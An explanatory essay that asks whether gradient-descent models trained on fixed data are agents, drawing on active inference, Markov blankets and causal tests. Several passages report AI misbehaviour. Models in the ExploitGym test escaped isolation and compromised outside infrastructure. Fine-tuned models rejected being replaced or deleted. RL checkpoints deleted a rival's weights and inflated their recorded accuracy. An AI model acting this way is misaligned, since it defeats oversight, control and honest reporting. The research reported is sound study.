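# Do models trained by gradient descent on fixed data count as agents?

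## What is trained, on what data, and what could be the agent

In AI, an agent is roughly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word back to a 1973 paper and quotes a passage from a 1999 textbook stating that it had no accepted definition.

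Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights. Some networks learn from a collection of examples that people assembled beforehand. Others act, receive scores for what they did and learn from the results, so they produce much of their own training data. To test whether this difference decides which networks are agents, we need to be clear about where the data come from and which thing we are calling an agent.

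### Gradient descent

Both ways of learning usually rest on the same method, gradient descent. The designers pick a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly at its task. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

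In symbols, this is θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇L(θₖ), where θ is the weights, α is the step size, L is the loss, and k is the step number.

A toy network might have a single weight, w, and predict only whether the word after "the dog" is "barks" or "sings". It gives "barks" a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so if w starts at 0, p is 0.5. In the training text, the next word is "barks". A standard loss for prediction is −ln of the probability given to the word that actually came next, which here is 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is p − 1 = −0.5. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, which raises the probability of "barks" to 0.62 and lowers the loss to 0.47. Training a large language model involves the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights and a fresh batch of text at each step.

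The rule has no term for where the word "barks" came from. A person may have written it years ago, or the network may have produced it a second earlier.

### Fixed data, on-policy data and the ground between

Fixed data are a training set that is gathered before training starts and that the model's outputs cannot change during training. Language models usually begin with next-word prediction on a huge fixed collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, typically uses fixed data too. *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, writes the loss for that stage as −E[log π(y*|x)], which is the average, over prompts x and reference answers y*, of the negative log-probability that the model gives to the reference answer. This is the toy network's loss with whole answers in place of one word. The supply of reference answers stays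 the same while the model changes at every step. This holds even if a machine wrote the answers, since *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that answers from an earlier model are still external to the model being trained.

Reinforcement learning works differently. It trains a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In the cases that matter here, the policy is a neural network. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic loop. The system runs its current policy and records what happens. The training algorithm uses the rewards to estimate which change in the weights would raise the expected reward, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats the process with the new policy. The update, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α∇J(θₖ), adds the gradient instead of subtracting it because the aim is to increase J,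 the expected reward. Training data produced in this way by the current version of the model are called on-policy data.

Suppose the toy network is now trained by reinforcement learning. It again starts at w = 0, emits "barks" or "sings" with equal chance, and earns a reward of 1 for "barks" and 0 for "sings". In the simplest version of the method, w changes by step size × reward × the gradient of the log-probability of the emitted word. If the network emits "barks", w rises to 0.5, as it did with the fixed text. If it emits "sings", the reward is zero and w stays the same. If w starts at −5 instead, the probability of "barks" is below 1 per cent. Training on a fixed text containing "barks" would still raise w at the first step. Under reinforcement learning, the network would emit "barks" about once in 150 attempts, and w would not change until it did.

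Even in reinforcement learning on language models, according to *TMS*, the evolving policy produces only the responses, and the prompts come from outside it.

Offline reinforcement learning lies between these arrangements. Its data contain actions and rewards, but another policy collected them, once, and the learner never interacts with the environment during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for settings where exploration would be dangerous or expensive. The drawback, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that the learner cannot observe the results of actions that were never taken. The simplest offline method, behaviour cloning, copies the recorded action for each recorded situation, which is ordinary supervised learning.

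The usual labels for training methods are a poor guide to how far a model shapes its own training data. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a model learns by supervised imitation of its own correct, reasonably short answers, which the researchers sample afresh as the weights change. They also built a comparison version that refreshed the data only seven times over the equivalent of 350 steps, and they credit the method's effectiveness mainly to the fresh data rather than to a sophisticated objective. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model generates answers and then trains on a static set of those that pass a reward function's check. The paper classes this as offline reinforcement learning, although the model wrote the data and researchers can repeat the cycle as often as they like. Models therefore shape their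 own training data to different degrees, depending a good deal on how often someone refreshes the set.

### Four things that could be the agent

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, suspects that the source of a system's training data affects whether it is an agent. In this paper, agency means behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. Becoming an agent in this sense may require learning through interaction with the physical world, in addition to any training on fixed data. Reinforcement learning on coding problems would not meet that requirement either.

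Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, warns against inferring that a policy is an agent from the name alone. Researchers were calling policies agents by 1995, well before modern deep learning, so the name is no evidence about what today's training produces. Turner lists the on-policy loop, in which current behaviour affects future training data, among the reasons to expect agency from reinforcement learning, but considers it a weak one. Turner still leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning combines abilities from earlier training into the pursuit of goals.

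Part of the difficulty is that "is the model an agent?" has at least four possible subjects.

The narrowest candidate for the agent is the frozen model, a trained model whose weights no longer change. A frozen language model's internal state at any moment depends only on the text it has processed so far.

The training process is the whole procedure that turns data or reward into weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this process from the network it produces. A learning algorithm is always an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The network may do no searching at all, much as a bottle cap keeps water in without looking for ways to do so. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) goes further and counts the reinforcement-learning training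 process as an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces. A reviewer of Turner's essay takes a similar view, that the algorithm together with its training procedure has a much stronger claim to being an agent than the policy alone.

A third candidate is the deployed system, which consists of the frozen model, its tools, its memory and the software that keeps calling it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for this system and describes the bare model as a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses. The choice of candidate can change how one interprets events such as those of July 2026, when language models taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their intended isolation and compromised outside infrastructure. Shkolnikov takes the incident as strong evidence of capability and of a control problem, but not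 of malicious or deceptive agency in the models, since the prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the run going. Someone asking about the whole system could reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

The agent could also be a lineage, a series of successive models, each trained partly on data that earlier ones influenced. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov observe in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that a deployed model's outputs change the world, and that some of these changes can reach a later model's training data. Leventov had argued separately, in *How evolutionary lineages of LLMs can plan their own future and act on these plans*, that the internet can serve as such a lineage's memory of events, even though a single deployed model has none.

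Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes another candidate. He argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, give evidence that the choice of candidate can affect behaviour as well as vocabulary. They trained versions of five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, with no preferences or values in the training text. Models that learned "I am my weights" became 45 percentage points more likely than the originals to reject a plan to replace those weights and delete every copy. The same models approved a plan to shut down one deployment 74 per cent of the time when an identical deployment would take over its work, and 18 per cent of the time when the substitute was unrelated. These were answers to written scenarios, so they are weak evidence of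 what the models would do with real control over their own files.

Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue objectives through several planned steps, and keep some representation of the environment from one interaction to the next. A next-word predictor trained on fixed text and then frozen does not meet these requirements on its own, because each call starts from only the text supplied. Its training process carries the weights forward through many steps that reduce a single loss, but it does not change the text it learns from. If the predictor is given a browser, a file for notes and a program that calls it again after every result, the combined system can try to book a flight, register that the payment failed, and look for another way to pay. This system arguably meets all three requirements, even though the predictor's weights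 have not changed. A series of successive predictors is harder to classify. If one predictor's sentences end up on web pages from which its successor learns, there is a lasting effect and a kind of memory, but it is unclear whether anything in the series is pursuing an objective.

Bent's requirements bundle several ideas together. Four simpler criteria separate them better:

- Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Kulveit and colleagues apply to language models, holds that an agent reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it observes both by revising its model and by acting on the world.
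- Causal adaptation, the test in Kenton and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy were its actions to affect the world differently.
- Explanation by goals, an approach that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, counts a system as an agent if the assumption that it is trying to achieve something is a useful way to understand its behaviour.
- Internal planning concerns mechanism: Hubinger and colleagues look for a search inside the system for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents, while *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) looks for a representation that causes both a later word and the words that prepare for it, as when a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a".

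### Agents that exist only during training

A checkpoint is the model at one moment of a training run. When a model trains on fixed data, a checkpoint's predictions are used only to calculate the loss. In reinforcement learning they are actions, so the checkpoint may write code that a computer runs, and the outcome is used in the next update.

An intermediate agent is a checkpoint in a reinforcement-learning run that already pursues ends through its actions and whose actions supply later training data. Training on fixed data rules out such agents. An intermediate agent could affect the world before anyone had evaluated it. It could also influence what later checkpoints learn, which might matter even if the developers tested the finished model thoroughly.

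Most safety research studies deployed models, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, looked for harm during training. They trained eight fairly small open models on coding problems by reinforcement learning, using a program that ran the models' code and computed the reward. They added background to the standing instructions, for example that a file recorded the model's training performance and that developers might abandon a model that did poorly. With background alone, and no hint about what to do, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took at least one harmful action in 74.4 per cent of runs. The other seven models did so in 3.3 to 29.2 per cent. In one illustrative case, a model inserted a command to delete a rival model's weights into otherwise normal code, because the background mentioned a developer whose work the rival would make worthless.

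So models can take harmful actions well before deployment, at least when their instructions contain a motive. This is weaker evidence that intermediate checkpoints are agents, because the researchers wrote the motive themselves and marked a whole run as risky after a single bad output. By Shkolnikov's reasoning, an objective supplied by the prompt does not belong to the model. We cannot tell from the percentages whether a checkpoint that inflates its recorded accuracy is pursuing its own survival or continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine under threat.

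## A language model trained on fixed text: the active inference test

A language model being trained to predict the next word is the simplest case of learning from fixed data. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference explains perception and action as two ways of reducing a single quantity. Training on next-word prediction reduces almost exactly that quantity without any action, so whether the model counts as an agent under the theory depends largely on how much action the theory requires.

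### Surprise and variational free energy

Active inference starts from a generative model, a set of probabilities that connects a system's observations to the hidden states of the world that could have caused them. Suppose a person looks at their stone front step each morning. The hidden state, s, is whether the step is wet or dry, and the observation, o, is whether it looks dark or pale. The person believes that the step is wet one morning in five, and that it looks dark 80 per cent of the time when wet and 5 per cent of the time when dry.

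One morning the step looks dark. The householder's model gives "wet and dark" a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and "dry and dark" a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the total probability of a dark step, p(o), is 0.2. The surprise of an observation, measured in nats, is −ln p(o), where ln is the natural logarithm. Here it is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. An observation with a probability of 1 under the model would have a surprise of zero.

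Adding up over two hidden states is easy. A brain would have to add up over every state its world could be in, and Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls that sum obviously intractable. The way round it is to hold a provisional belief about the hidden states, q(s), and to score the belief with a quantity that does not need the sum. That quantity is variational free energy:

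F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here q(s) is the probability of hidden state s under the current belief, and p(o,s) is the joint probability of s and the actual observation o under the generative model. E_q is the average over hidden states, weighted by q.

By the rules of probability, p(o,s) equals p(s|o) × p(o), where p(s|o) is the correct belief about the hidden state once the observation is in. Substituting this into the definition splits F in two:

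F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The average on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the correct one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q(s) matches p(s|o). The remaining term, −ln p(o), is surprise. F therefore never falls below surprise, which is why textbooks call it an upper bound on surprise.

If the householder sees the dark step and still gives "wet" a probability of 0.2, F is 2.44 nats. At 0.5, it is 1.83. At 0.8, the answer from Bayes' theorem (0.16 divided by 0.2), F is 1.61 and equals the surprise. No other belief about that morning gives a lower F. *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia*, which simulates picture naming and translation with active inference, writes the same F as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from its starting point, and accuracy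 is how well it accounts for the observation. For the householder's final belief, complexity is 0.83 nats and accuracy is −0.78, which gives an F of 1.61.

A language model doesn't need the bound, because it computes a probability for every possible next word directly. Its training loss is surprise, so the fall in the toy network's loss from 0.69 to 0.47 nats was a fall in surprise.

### Two ways to lower surprise

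The householder can reduce the surprise below 1.61 nats by revising the model or by acting to make the world fit it. If a neighbour's new sprinkler turns out to wet the step three mornings in five, the revised probability of a dark step is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the surprise of seeing one falls to 0.69 nats. Alternatively, the householder can keep the original model, which gave a pale step a probability of 0.8, and dry the step before looking. The surprise of seeing pale stone is then −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats.

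*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) divides revision into changing beliefs about the present situation (perception) and changing the parameters of the generative model (learning). Action is separate from both because it changes the observations.

A network trained on fixed text can reduce its surprise only by revising its predictions, because it cannot change the text. Suppose it gives "sings" a probability of 0.8 and "barks" 0.2, and the text continues with "barks". The surprise is 1.61 nats, and training will lower it by making "barks" more probable. The network's output cannot change the word to "sings". Its next prediction is also based on the actual text, so a wrong guess does not affect later inputs. The weights determine only the probabilities, whereas with on-policy data, which the network helps generate, they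 also influence the words.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make the same distinction within the mathematics of inference in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. The standard variational methods of statistics and machine learning assume fixed observations. Active inference adds actions to the free energy, and in a closed loop those actions help generate the next observations. Training on fixed text looks like active inference without the actions.

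### Choosing an action

Action also needs a formula of its own, because nobody can calculate F for an observation that has not happened yet. Active inference uses expected free energy, an average over the observations that the system predicts it would get. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives it as

G(π) = Σ E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p(s,o)]

where π is a plan, the sum runs over future moments, and q now covers the states and observations that the system predicts if it carries out the plan. The system compares plans and takes the action that belongs to the one with the lowest G.

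Here p still describes how states produce observations, but it also gives high probability to the states the agent prefers. Active inference has no separate term for preferences, so it models a person who wants a dry step as someone who expects one and acts accordingly.

*Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia* splits G into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the states a plan would probably lead to and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Suppose the householder has an awning and prefers a dry step to a wet one in the proportion 0.8 to 0.2, and the forecast gives an even chance of a wet step. Putting the awning out lowers that chance to 0.05. This plan has a risk of 0.09 and an ambiguity of 0.21, so its G is 0.31 after rounding. Doing nothing has a risk of 0.22 and an ambiguity of 0.35,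 for a G of 0.57, so the householder puts the awning out.

Suppose the awning casts a shadow in which wet and dry stone each look dark half the time. A glance would then reveal nothing about whether the stone is wet. The ambiguity of the awning plan would rise to 0.69 and its G to 0.79, so the householder would leave the awning retracted. An agent of this kind therefore chooses plans for the information they provide as well as for their outcomes.

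The exact formula is still open to dispute. Kenny shows that an agent with discrete states can choose its actions by minimising a single divergence for both perception and action, without using expected free energy. This divergence coincides with F for perception, but for action it differs from one version of G by an entropy term. Under either formula, the agent has to predict how its observations would differ if it acted differently. A next-word predictor in training makes no such comparison, because the text will be the same whatever it does.

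### Markov blankets and self-evidencing

So far the example has assumed that we know where the householder ends and the world begins. Active inference draws this line with a Markov blanket. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) defines it as a division of variables into internal, external and blanket ones, where the internal variables are independent of the external ones given the blanket. The usual example is a cell. Once we know the complete state of its membrane, we learn nothing more about the chemistry inside by measuring the chemistry outside.

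Friston and others divide the blanket again, into sensory states, through which the world affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world. Kulveit and colleagues apply this division to language models, treating the pieces of text in the training set as sensory states and the model's outputs as active states.

The probability p(o) is the evidence for a model, so lowering surprise raises the evidence. The theory calls what an organism does across its blanket "self-evidencing", which means acting to maintain the evidence for its own model, and with it its own existence. For example, a human body "predicts" a temperature of about 37°C. Someone who is getting cold puts on a coat, which returns the body's sensations to those typical of a living human.

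Kenny compares this with language models. Organisms and language models both predict what comes next. A language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language. An organism's predictions depend on its history and on a requirement that its future sensations be typical of the steady state it must maintain. A model learning from fixed text has no such requirement, so training continues even if the next passage is gibberish and its loss goes up.

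### The case against passive learners

Researchers who work on active inference disagree about how much this matters. In the 2024 article *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, think it matters a great deal. They accept that brains and generative AI both rely on generative models, but say that a brain's model has to control the interactions that keep a body alive, so it has to capture how each movement changes sensory input. An animal also tests its model whenever it intervenes in the world. They argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and that the passive models of generative AI lack it.

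A barometer illustrates the value of intervention. A learner that only reads weather reports will find that the needle falls before storms, but it may not work out that the needle doesn't cause them. If it could push the needle down itself, it would find this out by seeing that no storm follows.

The article's highlights, which MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024) reprints, also state that purposeful interaction gives organisms a "sense of mattering" on which their later knowledge rests. *Active inference goes to school* similarly argues that encounters with the world become meaningful in an active learner because food and drink bear on its survival, whereas a language model adjusts its connections to reduce error on data it has been shown.

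Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, return to the subject and put more weight on whether a system chooses its own data. Models that learn passively cannot decide what to attend to, read or ignore, and so cannot direct their own learning. Animals make such choices constantly. An eye movement comes before almost every visual sensation, and even simple organisms have signals that distinguish the effects of their own movements from external events. A child watching a teacher seems passive but is choosing where to look, usually with some aim.

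They also give the best reply to their own position. A passive learner with a large and varied enough dataset might arrive at the same internal representations as an active one, because the data would record every relevant contingency. For example, a dataset of weather reports may well include an explanation of why pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. But they suggest that learning only from human data could limit the learner to what people already know, since it could not run experiments to discover more.

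The reply weakens the claim about understanding somewhat, because text contains many accounts of other people's experiments, and neither article reports an experiment that trains a passive and an active learner on matched information and compares what they understand. It weakens the claim about agency much less, because a model could learn all of carpentry perfectly from books without having any say in which books it read.

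The argument does not seem to require a body either. *Shared worlds, shared minds* gives the example of a digital sports coach that learns which advice helps by giving it to athletes and modelling how their performance changes. Such a coach would learn interactively without a body. The argument depends on whether the learner's actions help produce its later observations, which is also the difference between on-policy and fixed data.

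### The missing loop

Kulveit and colleagues reply to *Generating meaning* using the same theory, active inference. They think the distinction that paper draws is less fundamental than it looks. In their view, language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects.

Kulveit and colleagues first compare a language model's training to perception. Researchers in both machine learning and active inference have described reducing prediction error as approximate Bayesian inference. Proponents of active inference have always held that reducing prediction error is enough for a capable learner to build rich representations of the world, so they should expect language models to build them too. People who describe the models as parrots tend to predict that they won't. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that found such representations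 in language models.

They use the same idea to explain hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. If your only sensory input were overheard conversation that switched every few minutes to different speakers in a different year, you might hear that a woman drew her sword and threatened some heretics. To predict the next sentence, you would have to consider that this could be history, a fantasy novel or somebody playing a video game. Invented worlds would seem about as real to you as current events. The explanation is persuasive, though limited. It also shows that a language model's "senses" are unusual in having no single point of view and no present moment.

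When a model is in use, its output joins the text it processes next, with nothing to mark that output as its own. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a delusion in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. The comparison damages their position more than they allow. *Shared worlds, shared minds*, by Pezzulo and colleagues, holds that telling one's own actions from other events is a foundation of selfhood. If that is right, a model that cannot do so lacks this foundation as well as a fast feedback loop.

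They argue that the passivity of language models is mostly a matter of degree. A model has no limbs, but people publish its text, carry out its plans and feed its output into other software. Each word in a conversation is a tiny action. They borrow a distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated, and count language models as situated. On this view, a model's outputs already affect the world, but the model lacks feedback from those effects. In 2023, when they wrote, developers trained a new base model about once a year, and little of what the previous model had done entered the new training data. They call the feedback loop tighter when it runs on a shorter timescale, when successive models share more of their weights, and when the interaction makes up more of the training data.

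This is a matter of degree for a lineage of models. The share of a model's training text that its predecessors influenced can be 1 per cent or 30 per cent, and the gap between generations can be a year or a day. But a single model in a single training run on fixed data has no influence on that data, however soon its successor arrives. Kulveit and colleagues switch between the lineage and the single model, and their argument is much stronger for the lineage.

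*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an informal essay, develops the same ideas and acknowledges their limits. Active inference usually assumes continuous learning, with no division between training and use, and human active inference appears to include fixed expectations that work as wants. The essay also notes that whether the loop is closed depends on the world outside the model. This means, oddly, that two identical sets of weights could differ in how fully they count as active inference systems if one company trains on its chatbot's conversations and another deletes them. The essay adds that none of the feedback it describes requires GPT to be an agent or to have intentions in the usual sense. A closed loop may therefore be enough to make a system fit active inference but not to make it an agent in the sense that worries people.

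### Neural networks as "batch agents"

Leventov's *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* counts a model as an agent even if the loop is not closed. The essay starts from the free energy principle, Friston's more general claim that things which persist behave as if they were minimising free energy. In the principle's classical form, an agent is any collection of variables that interacts with the rest of the universe only through a Markov blanket. Deep neural networks meet this definition, as do the chips they run on, the series of models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and the series of Nvidia processors from the P100 to the H100.

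The argument against passivity comes from Fields and Levin (2022). *Regulative development as a model for origin of life and artificial life* treats the exchange of information between a physical system and its environment as two-way. Leventov quotes their conclusion that fully passive training is unrealistic as a model of a system that physically interacts with a real environment, and that fully autonomous exploration is equally unrealistic. If every physical system that receives information from its environment also sends some back, no network is completely passive.

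The symmetry of physical interaction is hard to fault as physics, but it does not settle whether a system is an agent. That depends on whether the system's predictions about its influence shape how it uses that influence. A training run on fixed text does affect its surroundings. It heats a building and produces a loss curve, and an engineer who dislikes the curve may stop the run and choose different text for the next one. A book also affects its surroundings. It absorbs heat from the reader's hand, and a dull one makes the reader put it down and pick up another, but we would not usually infer that the book is choosing its readers.

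Leventov calls a deployed network a "batch agent". Many copies of one network may run at once on different chips, and Leventov treats them as a single agent because together they still meet the independence condition. During training, such an agent could tell one batch of data from the next, but everything within a batch would arrive at once. After training, it could not tell earlier requests from later ones, except within a single chat. Leventov reasons that it therefore cannot plan outside a chat during deployment. It does plan during training, in the sense that changes to its weights affect its later performance, and so whether its developers release it.

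That sentence depends heavily on what "planning" means. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss on the current batch, and no step in the calculation predicts what the developers will do. Leventov leaves open how primitive this planning might be.

The essay describes self-evidencing on two timescales, one of which spans generations of models. Models that people find useful have descendants, while failures such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay do not, so the lineage behaves as if it were trying to make itself needed. Leventov includes the developers' beliefs in the lineage's internal states. This makes it much easier to accept that lineages plan, since developers obviously do, but it also makes the claim less informative about the networks.

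Leventov makes a prediction that researchers could test on a single model. A chat model trained only to predict existing text should begin to predict dialogues between itself and the user, instead of imitating the dialogues in its training data. Researchers could measure this by how strongly an internal feature representing the model itself activates. Stronger evidence would be a model that asks about an ambiguous request when nobody does so in the training dialogues. This prediction is the most useful part of the essay for this report because testing it could show that active inference is wrong about language models.

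### Rocks, reflexes and steam engines

Leventov's starting definition admits almost anything. If a boundary and persistence are enough to make something an agent, then a rock on a beach is an agent. Its surface separates its interior from the air, and once we know the state of the surface, knowing the state of the air doesn't help us infer anything more about the interior. The temperature inside follows the weather with a delay, so an observer could treat it as an estimate of how warm the day has been. The rock also gives off heat, which slightly changes the air around it, and it lasts for thousands of years.

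Leventov accepts that if a system counts as an agent under the active inference test, its surroundings also count as an agent, with the system as their environment. By this test, a network being trained on fixed text is an agent, and so is everything outside the network, including the text. Because the test gives the same result on both sides of every boundary, it cannot show that the network has something the text lacks.

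Bruineberg and colleagues make a deeper version of this objection. They trace Markov blankets to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced them as a property of statistical models. In a diagram of variables and influences, a variable's blanket consists of the variables that directly affect it, the ones it directly affects, and any others that directly affect the ones it affects. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish these "Pearl blankets", which help scientists simplify calculations, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not justify treating them as real boundaries, and that doing so requires further assumptions.

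Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same neurons in the spine, which move the leg. If we treat the brain's command as the internal state, the spinal neurons are its active state. The hammer also affects those neurons, so under the formal definition, it is part of the patient's blanket. If we treat the spinal neurons as internal instead, the leg's movement becomes the active state, and anybody who kicks the leg becomes part of the blanket. The blanket can be worked out mathematically in either case, but only after someone has decided what to call internal. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the spinal neurons infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer, and think the neurons would then be a very unusual agent.

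We can also draw a Markov blanket around a language model, and in more than one place. If we treat the whole network as internal, the prompt supplies the sensory states and the output supplies the active states. If we treat one middle layer as internal, the layer below supplies the sensory states and the layer above the active states. A data centre full of copies has a boundary too. Finding a blanket therefore doesn't settle whether to look for an agent in the frozen model, the deployed system or the lineage, because each of them has one.

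Bruineberg and colleagues also mention an analysis showing that a steam engine coupled to a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates the engine's speed, can be described as performing active inference. The analysis raises the question of what anyone gains from that description.

Leventov replies that agency comes in degrees. Since everything is formally an agent under the broad definition, researchers can turn to the interesting question of how much agency each thing has and of what kind. Leventov considers networks more interesting agents than rocks, and follows the biologist Michael Levin in holding that experiments should decide where a system belongs on the scale. The right level is the description that lets us predict and control the system most efficiently. Mass and temperature are enough for a rock, but with a chess program it is more efficient to assume that it is trying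 to win.

Seth and colleagues offer a more careful version in their response to Bruineberg and colleagues. They agree that people should not infer real boundaries from a statistical tool, but they object to the sharp division because scientists often begin with a convenient description and gradually add detail about the mechanism. They apply this to the difference between being a model and having one. A governor is a model of the engine only to an outside observer, while a brain is better described as having a model that it uses for inference. Scientists are justified in saying that a system has a model when this leads to testable predictions they would not have made otherwise, and the distinction comes in degrees.

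Treating the question as a matter of degree saves the theory from absurd conclusions about rocks. But if we rank systems by how flexible their goals are or how rich their models are, those measures distinguish the systems, and the Markov blanket and the free energy bound add very little. This is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues predicted. Seth and colleagues reply that the added features are part of the explanation. That seems fair for biology, where the blanket helps specify which boundary a model is about. For a language model, we still have to decide which features count.

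A single scale of agency will not work either. A model trained on fixed text would rank far above the governor for the richness of what it represents but at the bottom for influence over what it learns from, so its overall score would depend on how we weighted the two.

### Description and choice

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the theory. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) words the general principle cautiously, saying that persisting biological systems "can be described as if they minimize free energy", which is a claim about which descriptions fit. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* argues that much of the confusion arises because people use one name for both a theory of agency and an intelligence architecture, a particular way of building a mind. A system with that architecture would represent its options, predict the outcome of each, and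 choose one on that basis.

The householder puts the awning out because they predict that it will keep the step dry. If they learn that the awning leaks, their prediction changes, and so does their choice. The rock, by contrast, would go on warming in the sun exactly as before even if we arranged for warmth to crack it.

A language model learning from fixed text fits the description of a system that minimises free energy more literally than almost anything else. Its training procedure computes the surprise of each word and changes the weights to reduce it, so we don't have to infer this from its behaviour. But the procedure never compares possible actions by what the model would observe after each, because the text already fixes the next observation. The model in training is therefore not an agent by the test of selecting actions by their predicted consequences, and making it larger or more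 accurate would not change that.

The model may still learn a lot about choosing. The text includes generals' letters about which road to take, chess players' notes on moves they rejected, and advice columns. A model can better predict a letter in which a general weighs a mountain road against a valley road if it represents both roads, what the general expects on each, and which outcome the general would prefer. The loss is lower when the model predicts the general's decision correctly, even if the general chose badly and lost the army. The model can therefore acquire the components of decision-making from data that never depended on any decision of its own.

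## A thermostat, a mouse and a trained policy: the causal test

The householder would reconsider the awning on learning that it leaked. This kind of response suggests a test for agency that doesn't require knowing what the system represents. Kenton and colleagues developed it into a formal definition and an experimental procedure. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Tests based only on what a system actually does, such as how well a goal compresses a description of its behaviour, can misclassify the rock as an agent because it stops the water so well.

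### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

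A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. Its expected utility is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The experimenter could instead change only the ice, so that the mouse reaches its chosen square just 25 per cent of the time. Going left is then the best way to end up on the right, and its expected value is again 0.70. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should go right, since it will probably slip to the left, where the cheese probably is.

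The mouse can adapt only to changes it can discover, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the ice repeatedly, letting it learn from earlier trials. The experimenter changes the slipperiness of the ice or the cheese's usual location, keeps that change in place for every trial, lets the mouse finish learning, and records which way it goes. Secretly moving the cheese for a single trial would be an unfair test, because even the cleverest mouse would go the wrong way.

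The notation distinguishes these kinds of change. The mouse's choice (D), its position (X) and its utility (U) are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single trial. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how it comes about. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for D, the slipperiness of the ice for X, and how likely the cheese is to be on each side for U. The test is whether the decision rule responds to changes in the other mechanisms.

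Responding to what happens in a trial is not enough to pass the causal test. Suppose the mouse can smell which square holds the cheese and has a fixed instinct to walk towards the smell. It gets the cheese 75 per cent of the time wherever the cheese is, so it looks adaptable. But if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side, its success rate drops to 25 per cent and stays there. A mouse that could learn would start walking away from the smell and get back to 75 per cent.

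### How the algorithm finds an agent

The procedure doesn't assume in advance which variables are decisions, or that any are. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others constant, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the procedure draws an arrow from the first to the second. In the mouse example, arrows run from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. None run the other way, because changing the decision rule doesn't change how slippery the ice is.

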